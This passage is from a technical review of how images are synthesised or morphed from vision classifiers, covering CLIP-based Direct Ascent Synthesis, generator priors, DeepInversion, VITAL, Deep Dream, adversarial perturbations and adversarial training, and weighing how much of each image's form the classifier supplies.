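Fort and Whitaker illustrate what each part contributes with one comparison. Optimising the pixels directly gives a noisy, adversarial pattern. Adding the transformations and the three CLIP models introduces some structure, but the image is still incoherent. Adding the layers as well makes it coherent. They say one CLIP model is enough, though some were particularly bad at producing images for no obvious reason.

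The power (squared magnitude) of the waves in a DAS image falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f², as in photographs. Fort and Whitaker take this as evidence that the layers guide the optimiser towards natural images. This spectrum is weak evidence about CLIP itself, since the layers already favour broad patterns. MACO images have a natural spectrum by construction, whichever class they show.

DAS can also start from a photograph. In one example, Fort and Whitaker began with a landscape containing a road and used different prompts to change the road surface, add a volcano in the background or turn the scene to winter. The layout stayed largely the same. These edits show that DAS can add new content in a plausible place, but most of the scene's structure came from the photograph.

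All this evidence consists of example images, and Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies between prompts and runs. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| DAS, one CLIP model | 161.8 |
| DAS, three CLIP models | 121.6 |
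| Method of D’Orazio and colleagues | 72.5 |
| Three trained image generators | 12.2 to 27.5 |

By this measure, DAS images are much less realistic than those of trained generators. The three CLIP models also improve the images by more than the marginal amount Fort and Whitaker describe. The method of D'Orazio and colleagues does better, but it starts from a blurred version of a photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, and steers the result towards other photographs with similar embeddings. Some of the form may therefore come from those photographs.

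### Why noise and recognisable images can coexist

These results are compatible with the noisy images that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker write that the images matching an embedding include both interpretable pictures and noisy adversarial patterns. Salvatore and colleagues' optimiser stopped at the first accepted image it reached, whereas DAS takes a different route to a different image.

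A constraint could lead the optimiser to recognisable images even if they made up a tiny fraction of the accepted set, so finding some does not tell us how common they are. The constraint also does not single them out by itself. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with fixed Fourier magnitudes still has about 75,000 free phases, and random phases usually produce something like clouds. Adjusting the phases to produce a recognisable shark requires the classifier's gradient.

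### How much form could the constraint supply?

The constraint is the same for every class, so a blur or a fixed set of magnitudes cannot determine whether the result is a shark or a cheeseburger. This is the best reason to attribute the recognisable class to the classifier. Yosinski and colleagues also point out that some of their beetle images have structure spanning more than 100 pixels, while each blur is about one pixel wide. Even 25 such blurs are equivalent to one blur five pixels wide. They conclude that a classifier's weights contain "not only the jaguar's spots, but to some extent also its four legs", and that earlier constraints were too weak to reveal this.

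However, a constraint can make a collection of cues look more like an object. A smoothness constraint joins separate patches and gives them continuous outlines. Researchers sometimes ask for a whole object more directly. For images of national flags, Fort and Whitaker added the prompt "cohesive single subject" and subtracted "multiple exposure". In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to the centre of the image so that the optimiser would produce one central object instead of scattered fragments. A single central object in such an image is therefore not evidence that the network represents objects as wholes.

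The constraints determine so little about the image that written words also satisfy them, because letters have broad strokes and remain legible after a shift. Images optimised with CLIP tend to spell out the prompt. The written word is strong evidence for a caption, even though it shows nothing of the object's form. Fort and Whitaker suppress this text by subtracting the prompt "Optical Character Recognition".

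Wybitul and colleagues found the same behaviour when they applied DAS to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They matched images to the model's internal representations of more than 100 words and phrases, instead of maximising a class score. They asked GPT-5 what each image showed. Without a hint, it reliably recognised only animals. When the question named the category, it recognised more than half of the animals and about 70 per cent of the seasons in images made from the first layer, but almost none of the famous people. Guessing among four seasons would be right a quarter of the time, so the result for seasons is less impressive than it looks. Many of the images GPT-5 recognised would be hard for people to recognise.

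The constraints therefore do not guarantee a recognisable picture, let alone a complete object. The clearest whole scenes come from DAS with CLIP, which was trained on captions describing entire images. A classifier trained only on class labels may contain less information about form, as suggested by the scrambled animals that Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained from such classifiers. Running DAS on a network with random weights would help to separate the effect of the constraint from that of training, since any connected shapes that still appeared would have to come from the constraint or the network's architecture.

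## How much of a realistic class image comes from the classifier?

Class images become much more realistic when a method also uses information from real photographs. That information may come from an image generator, from statistics stored in the classifier, or from a set of photographs of the class. Using it makes it harder to tell which parts of the image come from the classifier. If the image shows a complete bird, for example, the bird's form may come from the photographs instead.

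### Optimising a generator's input

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, connected a generator to a classifier and optimised the code instead of the pixels. At each step the generator turns the code into an image, and the classifier computes the image's class score. Backpropagation then finds the gradient of the score with respect to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The best code is

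y* = argmax [S_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where y is the code, G(y) is the generated image and λ is 0.005. They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs, which substantially improved the images.

The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their codes. A photograph's code was the set of activations it produced in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. Training rewarded the generator for matching the original photograph's pixels and features, and for producing images that another network could not distinguish from photographs.

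Many of the resulting class images show a whole object, such as a single table lamp with its shade and base. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even a classifier's output units capture global structure, although their earlier work on fooling images had suggested that classifiers need only the features that distinguish a class from others.

However, only some generators produced whole objects. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments, while codes from its fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole image, gave much more coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that convolutional codes are harder to optimise because each number affects only a small area. Even so, the classifier was the same in both cases, so the coherence clearly depends on the generator too.

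### Sampling with a learned prior

Optimising a code tends to give nearly the same picture every time. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the results were close-ups of a single plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, obtained more variety by treating the task as drawing samples from a probability distribution:

p(x|c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)

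Here p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images, and p(c|x) is the probability the classifier gives to class c. Each update is

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term is the prior, which makes the image look more natural, whatever its class. The ε₂ term raises the probability of the chosen class. The N(0, ε₃²) term is random noise, which helps the process explore different images. Plain gradient ascent has only the ε₂ term, and the squared-pixel penalty amounts to a very simple ε₁ term.

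Nobody can calculate p(x) for natural images directly. But a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise, gives an approximate gradient. If R(x) is the cleaned-up version of x, the difference R(x) − x points towards more probable images. Applying the same idea to a generator's code h gives

h_{t+1} = h_t + ε₁(R(h_t) − h_t) + ε₂ ∂log p(c|G(h_t))/∂h_t + N(0, ε₃²)

In the best version, R consists of the generator, which turns the code into an image, followed by CaffeNet, which turns the image back into a code. The settings were ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, so there was almost no noise. The process still moved between different-looking images much faster than the earlier method did, and Nguyen and colleagues say the learned prior is the only difference between the two. The greater variety of cardoons is therefore evidence more about the prior than about the classifier. With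 a large ε₁, the images became generic and lost the features of their class.

### A whole zebra from stripes alone

When images are sampled in proportion to p(x)p(c|x), a realistic prior p(x) can hide what the classifier has not learned. Suppose a generator draws only complete horses and complete zebras, equally often. The classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.99 when it detects stripes and 0.01 otherwise, regardless of legs, heads or hooves. Then 99 per cent of the samples for "zebra" are complete zebras with four legs, although the classifier contributed only the stripes.

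Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator was responsible for the form of the images. They trained three classifiers, each on 2,000 classes made up of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. To make the copies, they shuffled the quarters of each picture for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the picture for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects for the altered classes, and often coherent, realistic ones for the normal classes.

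This shows that the classifier's gradient can override the generator's tendency to produce whole objects. It is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, because the control made the arrangement of parts useful for telling classes apart. To separate "brambling" from "cut-up brambling", a network must learn how the parts of the bird fit together. It may not need to learn this if it only separates bramblings from other classes, and the generator could then still supply a whole bird by default.

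A related experiment has the same limitation. The synthesised images for "school bus" usually failed to show a complete bus. Only 2 per cent of the training photographs for that class showed a complete bus in a standard view, compared with 31 per cent for table lamps. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views of five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network. The new "school bus" images showed entire buses with wheels and windows, but the new labels had required the network to recognise the view itself.

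Another control is to synthesise classes missing from the generator's training data. The ImageNet generator produced realistic alleys and hotel rooms when paired with a classifier for 205 types of place. But streets and furniture appear in ImageNet photographs, so the generator may have needed only to recombine familiar parts. When Nguyen, Clune and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, the generator failed to produce good images of "giraffe" and "people", neither of which is an ImageNet class. The giraffe result suggests that the generator has to supply much of an unfamiliar animal's form. However, people appear in ImageNet photographs, and the captioning network was easy to fool, so the failures may not be due only to the missing classes.

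Keeping the generator fixed while varying the classifier's training gives more direct evidence that the classifier matters. The images were blurry at first and became clearer as the classifier's accuracy rose. For "swimming trunks", they first showed people against blue ocean and only later the garment. A classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet gave worse but still recognisable images, although its accuracy on new photographs was 20.2 per cent instead of 57.4. A poor classifier can therefore be enough to produce a recognisable image when the generator is good.

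Image quality is an unreliable measure of what different classifiers have learned. The images were best for CaffeNet, whose features the generator was trained to turn back into images, and worse for two newer networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Either the generator suited the newer networks less well or their greater depth weakened the gradient.

Newer generators make it harder to tell which details come from the classifier. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. It guides the model with a feature map, a record of a network's activations at each position in an image. Many images fit the same map, so the model can produce several. Details that differ between them must come from the diffusion model, but details they share could come from either network.

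### Statistics stored in the classifier

DeepInversion avoids a separate generator. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (the activations of one filter across the image). During training these layers store a running mean and variance for every channel. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, start from random noise and add a penalty to the classification objective:

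R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

For each layer l, μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances over a batch of synthetic images, and m_l and v_l are the stored means and variances. The objective also penalises total variation and large pixel values.

The stored values come from photographs, but they are part of the classifier, which uses them whenever it classifies an image. They are averages over all classes and positions, so they contain no separate record of what a bear looks like or where its ears belong. The class-specific form in a DeepInversion image is therefore easier to attribute to the classifier than the form in a generator's image.

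With the added penalty, four other ImageNet classifiers assigned between 80.1 and 94.4 per cent of the images to the intended class, compared with 6.7 to 28.0 per cent without it. Yin and colleagues note that the images keep details such as bear heads and fur patterns, while backgrounds are mostly reduced to green for grass or blue for ocean. They suggest that the method may bring out the features the classifier uses to distinguish classes, but random starting pixels with the same distribution could also make the images alike.

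### Can a new network learn from synthetic images?

Yin and colleagues tested how much information their images contain by training new networks on them. They used knowledge distillation, in which an untrained network, the student, learns to reproduce the class probabilities that the original classifier, the teacher, assigns to each image. The teacher was a ResNet-50 with 77.3 per cent accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, and the student had the same architecture.

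| Images used to train the student | Number | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| MS-COCO photographs | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| Images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet | 215,000 | 64.0% |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| DeepInversion images, longer training with blended images | 140,000 | 73.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a student trained on optimised noise reached 13.6 per cent accuracy, just above the 10 per cent expected by chance. Penalties on the pixels alone raised this to 30.0 per cent, and using the stored statistics raised it to 91.4 per cent. Adding a term that favours images on which teacher and student disagree raised it to 93.3 per cent, close to the teacher's 95.4 per cent.

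These results show that DeepInversion images are useful for training, but not that they depict the classes accurately. The MS-COCO photographs were not chosen to represent ImageNet's classes, yet they worked better than DeepInversion images under the same training schedule. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained students on rotated, sheared and recoloured crops of a single photograph. Almost none of ImageNet's classes appeared in the photograph, but a student still reached 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Much of the class information must have come from the teacher's probabilities.

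The choice of image still matters. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, Asano and Saeed obtained 66.1 per cent accuracy with a dense picture of animals and 19.5 per cent with random noise. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that synthetic images should closely approximate the original training data. The single-photograph result counts against a strict version of this claim. So does *IDeaL* (2026), which starts from computer-generated patterns and reports competitive students without any real images. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) says that DeepInversion images often resemble "dream-like" textures, but finds them sufficient to train a student.

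Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation, so they store no batch statistics for the image to match. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, leave out the penalty for mismatched statistics and find that much of the background stays close to the initial noise. Their method ranks image patches by the transformer's attention weights and gradually drops the lowest-ranked ones. The patches it identifies as foreground reduced the classification loss from 10.78 to 0.12, while the background patches reduced it only to 10.69.

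Dropping the background made the optimisation up to 3.79 times faster, and student models did about as well or better. But some backgrounds had recognisable content, such as a gardener with sunflowers, or mountains and a lake with birds. Hu and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data, which a student model trained on such images may also learn.

### Matching photographs of the class

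VITAL, a more recent method that also works with vision transformers, does not maximise the class score at all. Instead, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise an image so that its activations resemble those of real photographs of the class:

1. The classifier processes 50 randomly chosen training photographs of the class, and the program records the activations of every channel in several layers.
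2. For each channel, the program sorts the activations of each photograph from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists.
3. It sorts the synthetic image's activations in the same way and pairs the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on.
4. The optimiser changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences, with small penalties on total variation and pixel values.

Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions, and the averaged list is 0, 0.4 and 1.2. The targets for the three positions are then 0, 1.2 and 0.4, and the mean squared difference is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.047. An image covered in dog faces would have too many high activations in a channel that detects faces, so the matching discourages repetition.

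But sorting discards position. The targets follow the synthetic image's existing order, so matching one channel does not determine where a feature appears. Deeper layers can still constrain the arrangement, because their activations each depend on a large area of the image. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, and say that all the methods they tested have trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

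VITAL can also weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. Layer-wise relevance propagation calculates this estimate by passing the unit's output backwards through the network and dividing it among the activations that produced it. The weighting removes features that accompany the relevant one, such as grass around an animal. VITAL uses it mainly for units inside the network, and not for the main class images.

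When Görgün and colleagues did apply it to the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the background faded and the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe a trade-off in which people understand the whole mushroom more easily, but the weighted image is closer to how the classifier reaches its decision. The classifier may therefore hardly use the stem that appears in the unweighted image.

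### How recognisable are VITAL images?

Görgün and colleagues used five networks to make images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then classified the images with a separate CLIP model. They compared the results with those of DeepInversion and MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in an image.

| Network | VITAL | MACO | DeepInversion | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.6% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 69.1% |
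| DenseNet121 | 58.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 63.5% | 7.2% | – | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 68.2% | 3.9% | – | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 56.0% | 17.5% | – | 65.8% |

VITAL's advantage is large, but MACO did unusually badly. ResNet50 assigned only 29.4 per cent of the MACO images generated from it to the intended class, whereas Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised most MACO images from a related network. The difference may be because MACO optimises small crops, while this test used the whole image.

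In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set for ResNet50. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class. The reference photographs can therefore change how recognisable an image is without changing the class the classifier assigns to it.

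In the first of two user studies, 58 people saw the name of each of ten classes, then rated images of it from 1 to 5. VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. The participants also described images without knowing the class. A text model measured how similar their descriptions were to the correct class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion.

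The second study gave 42 people the kind of test that Fel and colleagues had used, with partly covered photographs.

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The differences are much smaller for class units. The percentages are consistent with each person giving one answer per method. If so, VITAL led MACO by three answers out of 42. VITAL images are easier to name, but this study gives little evidence that they explain a class unit better than DeepInversion images do.

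### What can a network with random weights reproduce?

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), He, Wang and Hopcroft used VGG-19, a convolutional network, with random weights to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. They recorded its activations for a photograph and optimised white noise until it produced similar activations. The reconstructions were better than those from the trained network, especially in deeper layers. When they matched correlations between channels instead, the untrained network reproduced natural textures almost as well as the trained one.

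He et al. did not make class images. For most experiments, they used the random weights that had best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, but unselected random weights also gave reconstructions closer to the original than the trained network's. So when a method matches features of real photographs, a realistic result alone does not show that the network has learned anything about the objects in them.

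Testing on an untrained classifier matters more for VITAL than for methods that maximise a class score. An untrained classifier's "zebra" unit has no connection with zebras, so maximising it could not reliably produce one, even with an excellent generator. VITAL gets the class from reference photographs, so running it on an untrained network would show how much of a zebra can come from those photographs alone.

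## What happens to a photograph in an ordinary classifier?

When the optimiser starts from a photograph instead of noise, it could turn a complete object already in the image into another, but with an ordinary classifier it usually doesn't. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes two typical outcomes. If the optimiser can change the image freely, unnatural shapes spread across the whole picture. If it has to stay close to the photograph, the picture still looks the same, even when the classifier assigns it to a new class.

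### How Deep Dream works

Deep Dream is the best-known way of filling a photograph with unnatural shapes. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, presented it as a way to find out what each layer of a network detects. The user chooses a layer, not a class, and the program amplifies whatever the photograph already activates in that layer. In *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook with Google's code, the program in effect maximises

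L(x) = ½ Σ_i a_i(x)²

where a_i is the activation of unit i in the layer. The derivative of L with respect to an activation is the activation itself. A unit with an activation of 6 therefore has three times the influence on the gradient of a unit with an activation of 2, and a unit at zero has none.

Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, applied Deep Dream to videos of natural scenes. They used a fairly deep layer of GoogLeNet called inception_4d/pool, with 3 octaves, an octave scale of 1.8, 16 iterations and a step size of 1.5. An octave is one of the sizes at which the program processes the image. With Google's procedure, a frame of 2,732 by 1,366 pixels goes through these steps:

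1. The program makes two smaller copies of the frame, 1,518 and 843 pixels wide, each 1.8 times smaller than the last.
2. It takes the smallest copy and shifts it by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction.
3. It runs the copy through the network as far as the chosen layer, then uses backpropagation to find the gradient g of L with respect to the pixels.
4. It adds 1.5 × g / mean(|g|) to the image, reverses the shift and clips any values outside the permitted range.
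5. After 16 rounds of steps 2 to 4, it subtracts the original small copy, which leaves only the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy and starts again from step 2.

Dividing the gradient by its mean size makes each step change the pixel values by an average of 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, however weak the gradient is. If every step went in the same direction, the average change would reach about 72 levels after 48 steps, enough to see easily.

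The octaves let the program add patterns of different sizes. A dog's face 200 pixels wide spans almost a quarter of the smallest copy's width, but only 7 per cent of the full frame's. If the face first appears in the smallest copy, the two enlargements make it 648 pixels wide, and the later rounds add finer detail. In a TensorFlow tutorial on Deep Dream, the image made using a single size is noisy and its patterns all have a similar scale.

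### Why the patterns are often animals

Mordvintsev and colleagues explain Deep Dream as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one. The bird-like features then activate the layer more strongly, and the next step amplifies them further. If each step raised every activation by a tenth of its current value, ignoring the normalisation, activations of 0.2 and 0.1 would grow to about 2.2 and 1.1 after 25 steps, and the difference between them would grow from 0.1 to about 1.1.

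The starting image therefore affects what appears. In the examples from Mordvintsev and colleagues, towers and pagodas tend to form along horizons, buildings in rocks and trees, and birds and insects among leaves. The photograph's influence fades if the user keeps feeding the result back into the program. The notebook does this 100 times, enlarging the picture slightly after each round so that only the central 95 per cent of its width remains. By the end, the frame covers about 0.6 per cent of the original width. According to the notebook, random noise would work equally well as a starting point.

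The choice of layer determines how complex the patterns are. In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) processed the same scene with three layers of a network and kept the other settings fixed. An early layer produced geometric patterns, a middle layer produced parts of objects, and a deeper layer produced features of whole categories.

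Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the many animals to the training data, which was mostly pictures of animals. If many of a layer's units respond to fur, eyes or snouts, almost any texture will activate some of them. A network trained on pictures of places produced buildings instead, even from random noise, where they could not have come from a starting photograph.

The patterns do not depend only on the training data. The notebook also lets the user supply a second picture as a guide, such as one of flowers. For each position in the layer, the program finds the guide's best-matching activations and changes the image to strengthen the match. The same network then produces different patterns. The animals therefore appear partly because the program amplifies the strongest activations, and their frequency does not directly measure what the network has learned.

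Deep Dream also provides little evidence about whether a classifier has learned an animal's overall form. Its objective adds up the squared activations of all the units in one layer, and nothing in it favours a consistent animal. The hybrids that Mordvintsev and colleagues show, which they call "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish", therefore don't establish that the network has learned parts without learning which ones belong together. Later layers, which Deep Dream does not use, may be sensitive to the combination.

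### Amplifying a layer or maximising a class

Deep Dream can strengthen features in a photograph that class maximisation would suppress. Suppose a layer has two units, one for bird features and one for dog features, and a photograph activates them at 0.6 and 0.2. The gradient of Deep Dream's objective with respect to these activations is (0.6, 0.2), so it strengthens the bird features more than the dog features. If the class score for "dog" is twice the dog activation minus the bird activation, its gradient is (−1, 2). Maximising that score strengthens the dog features and suppresses the bird features, even though the photograph looked more like a bird.

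Deep Dream therefore changes a photograph visibly without morphing it towards a class. Mordvintsev and colleagues also maximised class scores, as in their images of dumbbells with arms attached, but they started those images from noise. To turn a photograph of a horse into a zebra, the optimiser has to raise the zebra score even if the horse activates no zebra features.

### A new label without a visible change

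Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would move a photograph into a chosen class. For a photograph x and a target class t, they wanted the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖ subject to class(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0,1]^n

where n is the number of pixel values. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t) instead. The loss is low when the classifier assigns the image to the target class, and the constant c sets how much a large change counts against the result. They used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients, and searched for a suitable value of c.

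"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes changes to photographs of various objects that made AlexNet classify every one as an ostrich. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals. Across 64 images, the average distortion, measured as the root mean square change in pixel values, was 0.006508 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255, roughly the size of a single Deep Dream step.

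These changes are too small to produce a visible morph sequence. An image halfway between the original and the altered photograph differs from each by less than one brightness level on average, so every image in the sequence looks the same. The changes are still enough to alter the classification because their effects on the class score add up over many pixels.

The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or trained on different examples, so the changes do not depend only on one network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results to suggest that even accurate classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Researchers still study the problem theoretically, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

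The ostrich experiment shows that an image can receive the label without having any of an ostrich's form, but the classifier might still respond to that form. For example, it might respond both to a long neck and to a faint pattern spread over the image. A search for the smallest change would find the faint pattern, because drawing a neck requires changing the pixels much more. Testing whether the classifier also responds to visible features requires a search that rules out faint patterns or makes them less effective.

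### Making the change visible

*Feature Accentuation* does this without a generator or an adversarially trained classifier. It starts from a photograph x₀ and optimises its Fourier waves z to maximise

S_c(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ‖f_l(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_l(τ(x₀))‖

The first term is the image's class score after a random transformation τ, which crops the image and adds noise. The second term penalises the distance between the image's activations f_l in one of the network's layers and the photograph's, rather than the distance between their pixels. Both images undergo the same transformation, and the program averages the objective over 16 such transformations at every step.

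The result depends heavily on the layer in which the penalty measures distance. A penalty on pixel distance leaves faint patterns all over the image, while a penalty in a very deep layer allows unnatural shapes to appear. Early and intermediate layers work best, because they confine the changes to parts of the photograph that matter for the class and make those changes visible. *Feature Accentuation* suggests that edge detectors in the early layers turn faint pixel patterns into large differences in activations, which the penalty then discourages.

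In one example, the method turns a photograph of an iguana into versions that resemble several other classes. An ordinary classifier's gradient can therefore visibly change a photograph towards a class when the constraints are suitable. This is consistent with the edits that Direct Ascent Synthesis made to a landscape using CLIP. But the photograph already contains a complete animal, so a convincing result doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has learned the whole form of the new class.

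A visible change can also mislead viewers about what the network detected in the original photograph. Raising the "schoolbus" score, one of those the iguana photograph suppressed most, changed the picture substantially, even though the network had not detected anything like a school bus in the original. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the target class very clearly may hardly change. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends fading out changes in areas that contributed little to the original score. The faded image explains the original score better, but it is less useful as a morph, because a morph has to add features that the photograph lacks.

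### Moving contours instead of adding patterns

Another approach moves the lines and edges already in the photograph. *Through a Steerable Lens* (Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani and colleagues, 2025) does this with phase-based extrapolation, which treats the classifier's gradient as a tiny movement towards the target class and amplifies it. The method borrows from a video technique that exaggerates movements too small to see.

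They first convert the image with a complex steerable pyramid, which describes it as many small wave patterns. Each pattern has its own place, size and orientation, unlike the waves of the Fourier transform, which extend over the whole image. A complex number represents each pattern:

S = A e^{iΦ}

As with Fourier waves, the amplitude A is the pattern's strength and the phase Φ is the position of its bands. The program calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it to find a phase change for every pattern:

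ΔΦ = arg(1 + (α/2A) ∂L/∂A + i(α/2A²) ∂L/∂Φ)

Here L is an objective that favours the target class, α sets the amplification, and arg is the angle of a complex number. The k-th image in the sequence has phases Φ₀ + kΔΦ and the original amplitudes.

For example, if ∂L/∂A is zero and the imaginary part of the expression is 0.1, the phase changes by about 5.7 degrees. If the pattern's bands repeat every 16 pixels, one step moves them a quarter of a pixel and eight steps move them two pixels. The extrapolation cannot continue indefinitely, because after 63 steps the bands are back where they started.

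The method also adds little noise because it keeps the amplitudes fixed. A flat black background has almost no amplitude at any scale, so changing the phases there has almost no effect. Plain gradient ascent can add noise to the same area.

Mahdisoltani and colleagues tested the method on small convolutional networks. The simplest one classified images of a white disk by whether the disk was above, below, left or right of the centre. The morph sequences moved the disk in the right direction but distorted its outline. They take this as evidence that the classifier responds to the disk's centre of mass and not to its precise shape. This is plausible given the task, but the method could also have caused the distortion. The same phase change moves bands that are twice as wide twice as far, so the outline formed by patterns with different band widths may change shape. Comparing the classifier's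 scores for a distorted disk and a round one in the same position would help to distinguish the explanations.

With handwritten digits, the openings of a 3 gradually closed to form an 8, and the lower loop of a 5 closed to form a 6. Using the Fourier transform instead gave less sharp digits that shifted and warped more as a whole. Mahdisoltani and colleagues also trained a network to tell happy faces from sad ones. In their three examples, the curve of the mouth, the openness of the eyes and the lines around a smile changed.

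These morph sequences are much easier to interpret than invisible changes, but they are weak evidence that a classifier relies more on shape than on other cues. The method mostly moves contours, so it tends to show changes of shape whatever else the classifier responds to. The tasks also favour shape, since digits differ mainly in shape and the face network only had to distinguish two expressions. The rest of the face comes from the photograph.

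In experiments with coloured digits, colour stayed essentially the same during the morph when it was random and irrelevant to the class. Mahdisoltani and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore colour. But a pure red digit has almost no amplitude in the green and blue channels, so changing the phases could hardly add green or blue anyway.

They then made each combination of digit and colour a separate class, so that colour became a cue. Morphs between colours such as cyan and yellow often added a diffuse blob of the target colour that did not follow the digit's outline. The classifier's confidence in the target class still rose, so a patch of the right colour could apparently raise it without being part of a well-formed digit.

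Mahdisoltani and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen transform and on the assumption that a fixed direction stays meaningful over a long distance. In a deep network, the gradient may point elsewhere after a few steps. They leave two things to future work: adaptive steps and measures of how faithfully the sequences represent the classifier. Without such measures, a smooth morph is not evidence that the classifier responds to each intermediate shape as the sequence suggests.

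Larger photographs would pose a further difficulty. A horse's plain flank has little amplitude at the scale of a zebra's stripes, so moving the existing patterns could not create strong stripes there. To turn the horse into a zebra, the optimiser would also have to raise the amplitudes, which would again allow it to add noise.

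## Why can an adversarially trained classifier turn one class into another?

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of restricting the optimiser. With an adversarially trained classifier, plain gradient steps can turn a photograph into one that people recognise as the new class, even though nothing in the optimisation favours smooth or realistic images.

### Training against worst-case changes

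Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the training objective as

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x is a training image, y is its correct class and δ is a change to the image. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and E denotes the average over the training data. For each image, a few gradient steps approximate the change of length at most ε that raises the loss most. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Ordinary training has the same objective with δ fixed at zero.

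Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, adversarially trained their ImageNet classifier with ε = 3 and seven gradient steps per image. A change of length 3, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about two brightness levels out of 255. In the earlier linear example, a change of that size raised the score by 11.8. Adversarial training penalises weights that allow such a gain.

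For a linear classifier, a change of length ε can lower the score w·x by at most ε‖w‖. Every nonzero weight therefore makes the classifier more vulnerable, whether or not it helps with real photographs. The neighbouring weights in the earlier example, 0.01 and −0.01, hardly affect a photograph's score, so setting both to zero makes the classifier more robust while barely reducing its accuracy. It also reduces noise in class images.

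Removing other weak cues does lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the class 95 per cent of the time. The task also has many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.04 for class +1 and −0.04 for class −1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it lies on the correct side of zero more than 99.99 per cent of the time. But shifting every weak feature by 0.08 towards the other class puts the average on the wrong side just as often. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the shift. An optimiser can change this classifier's answer only by making a large change to the strong feature.

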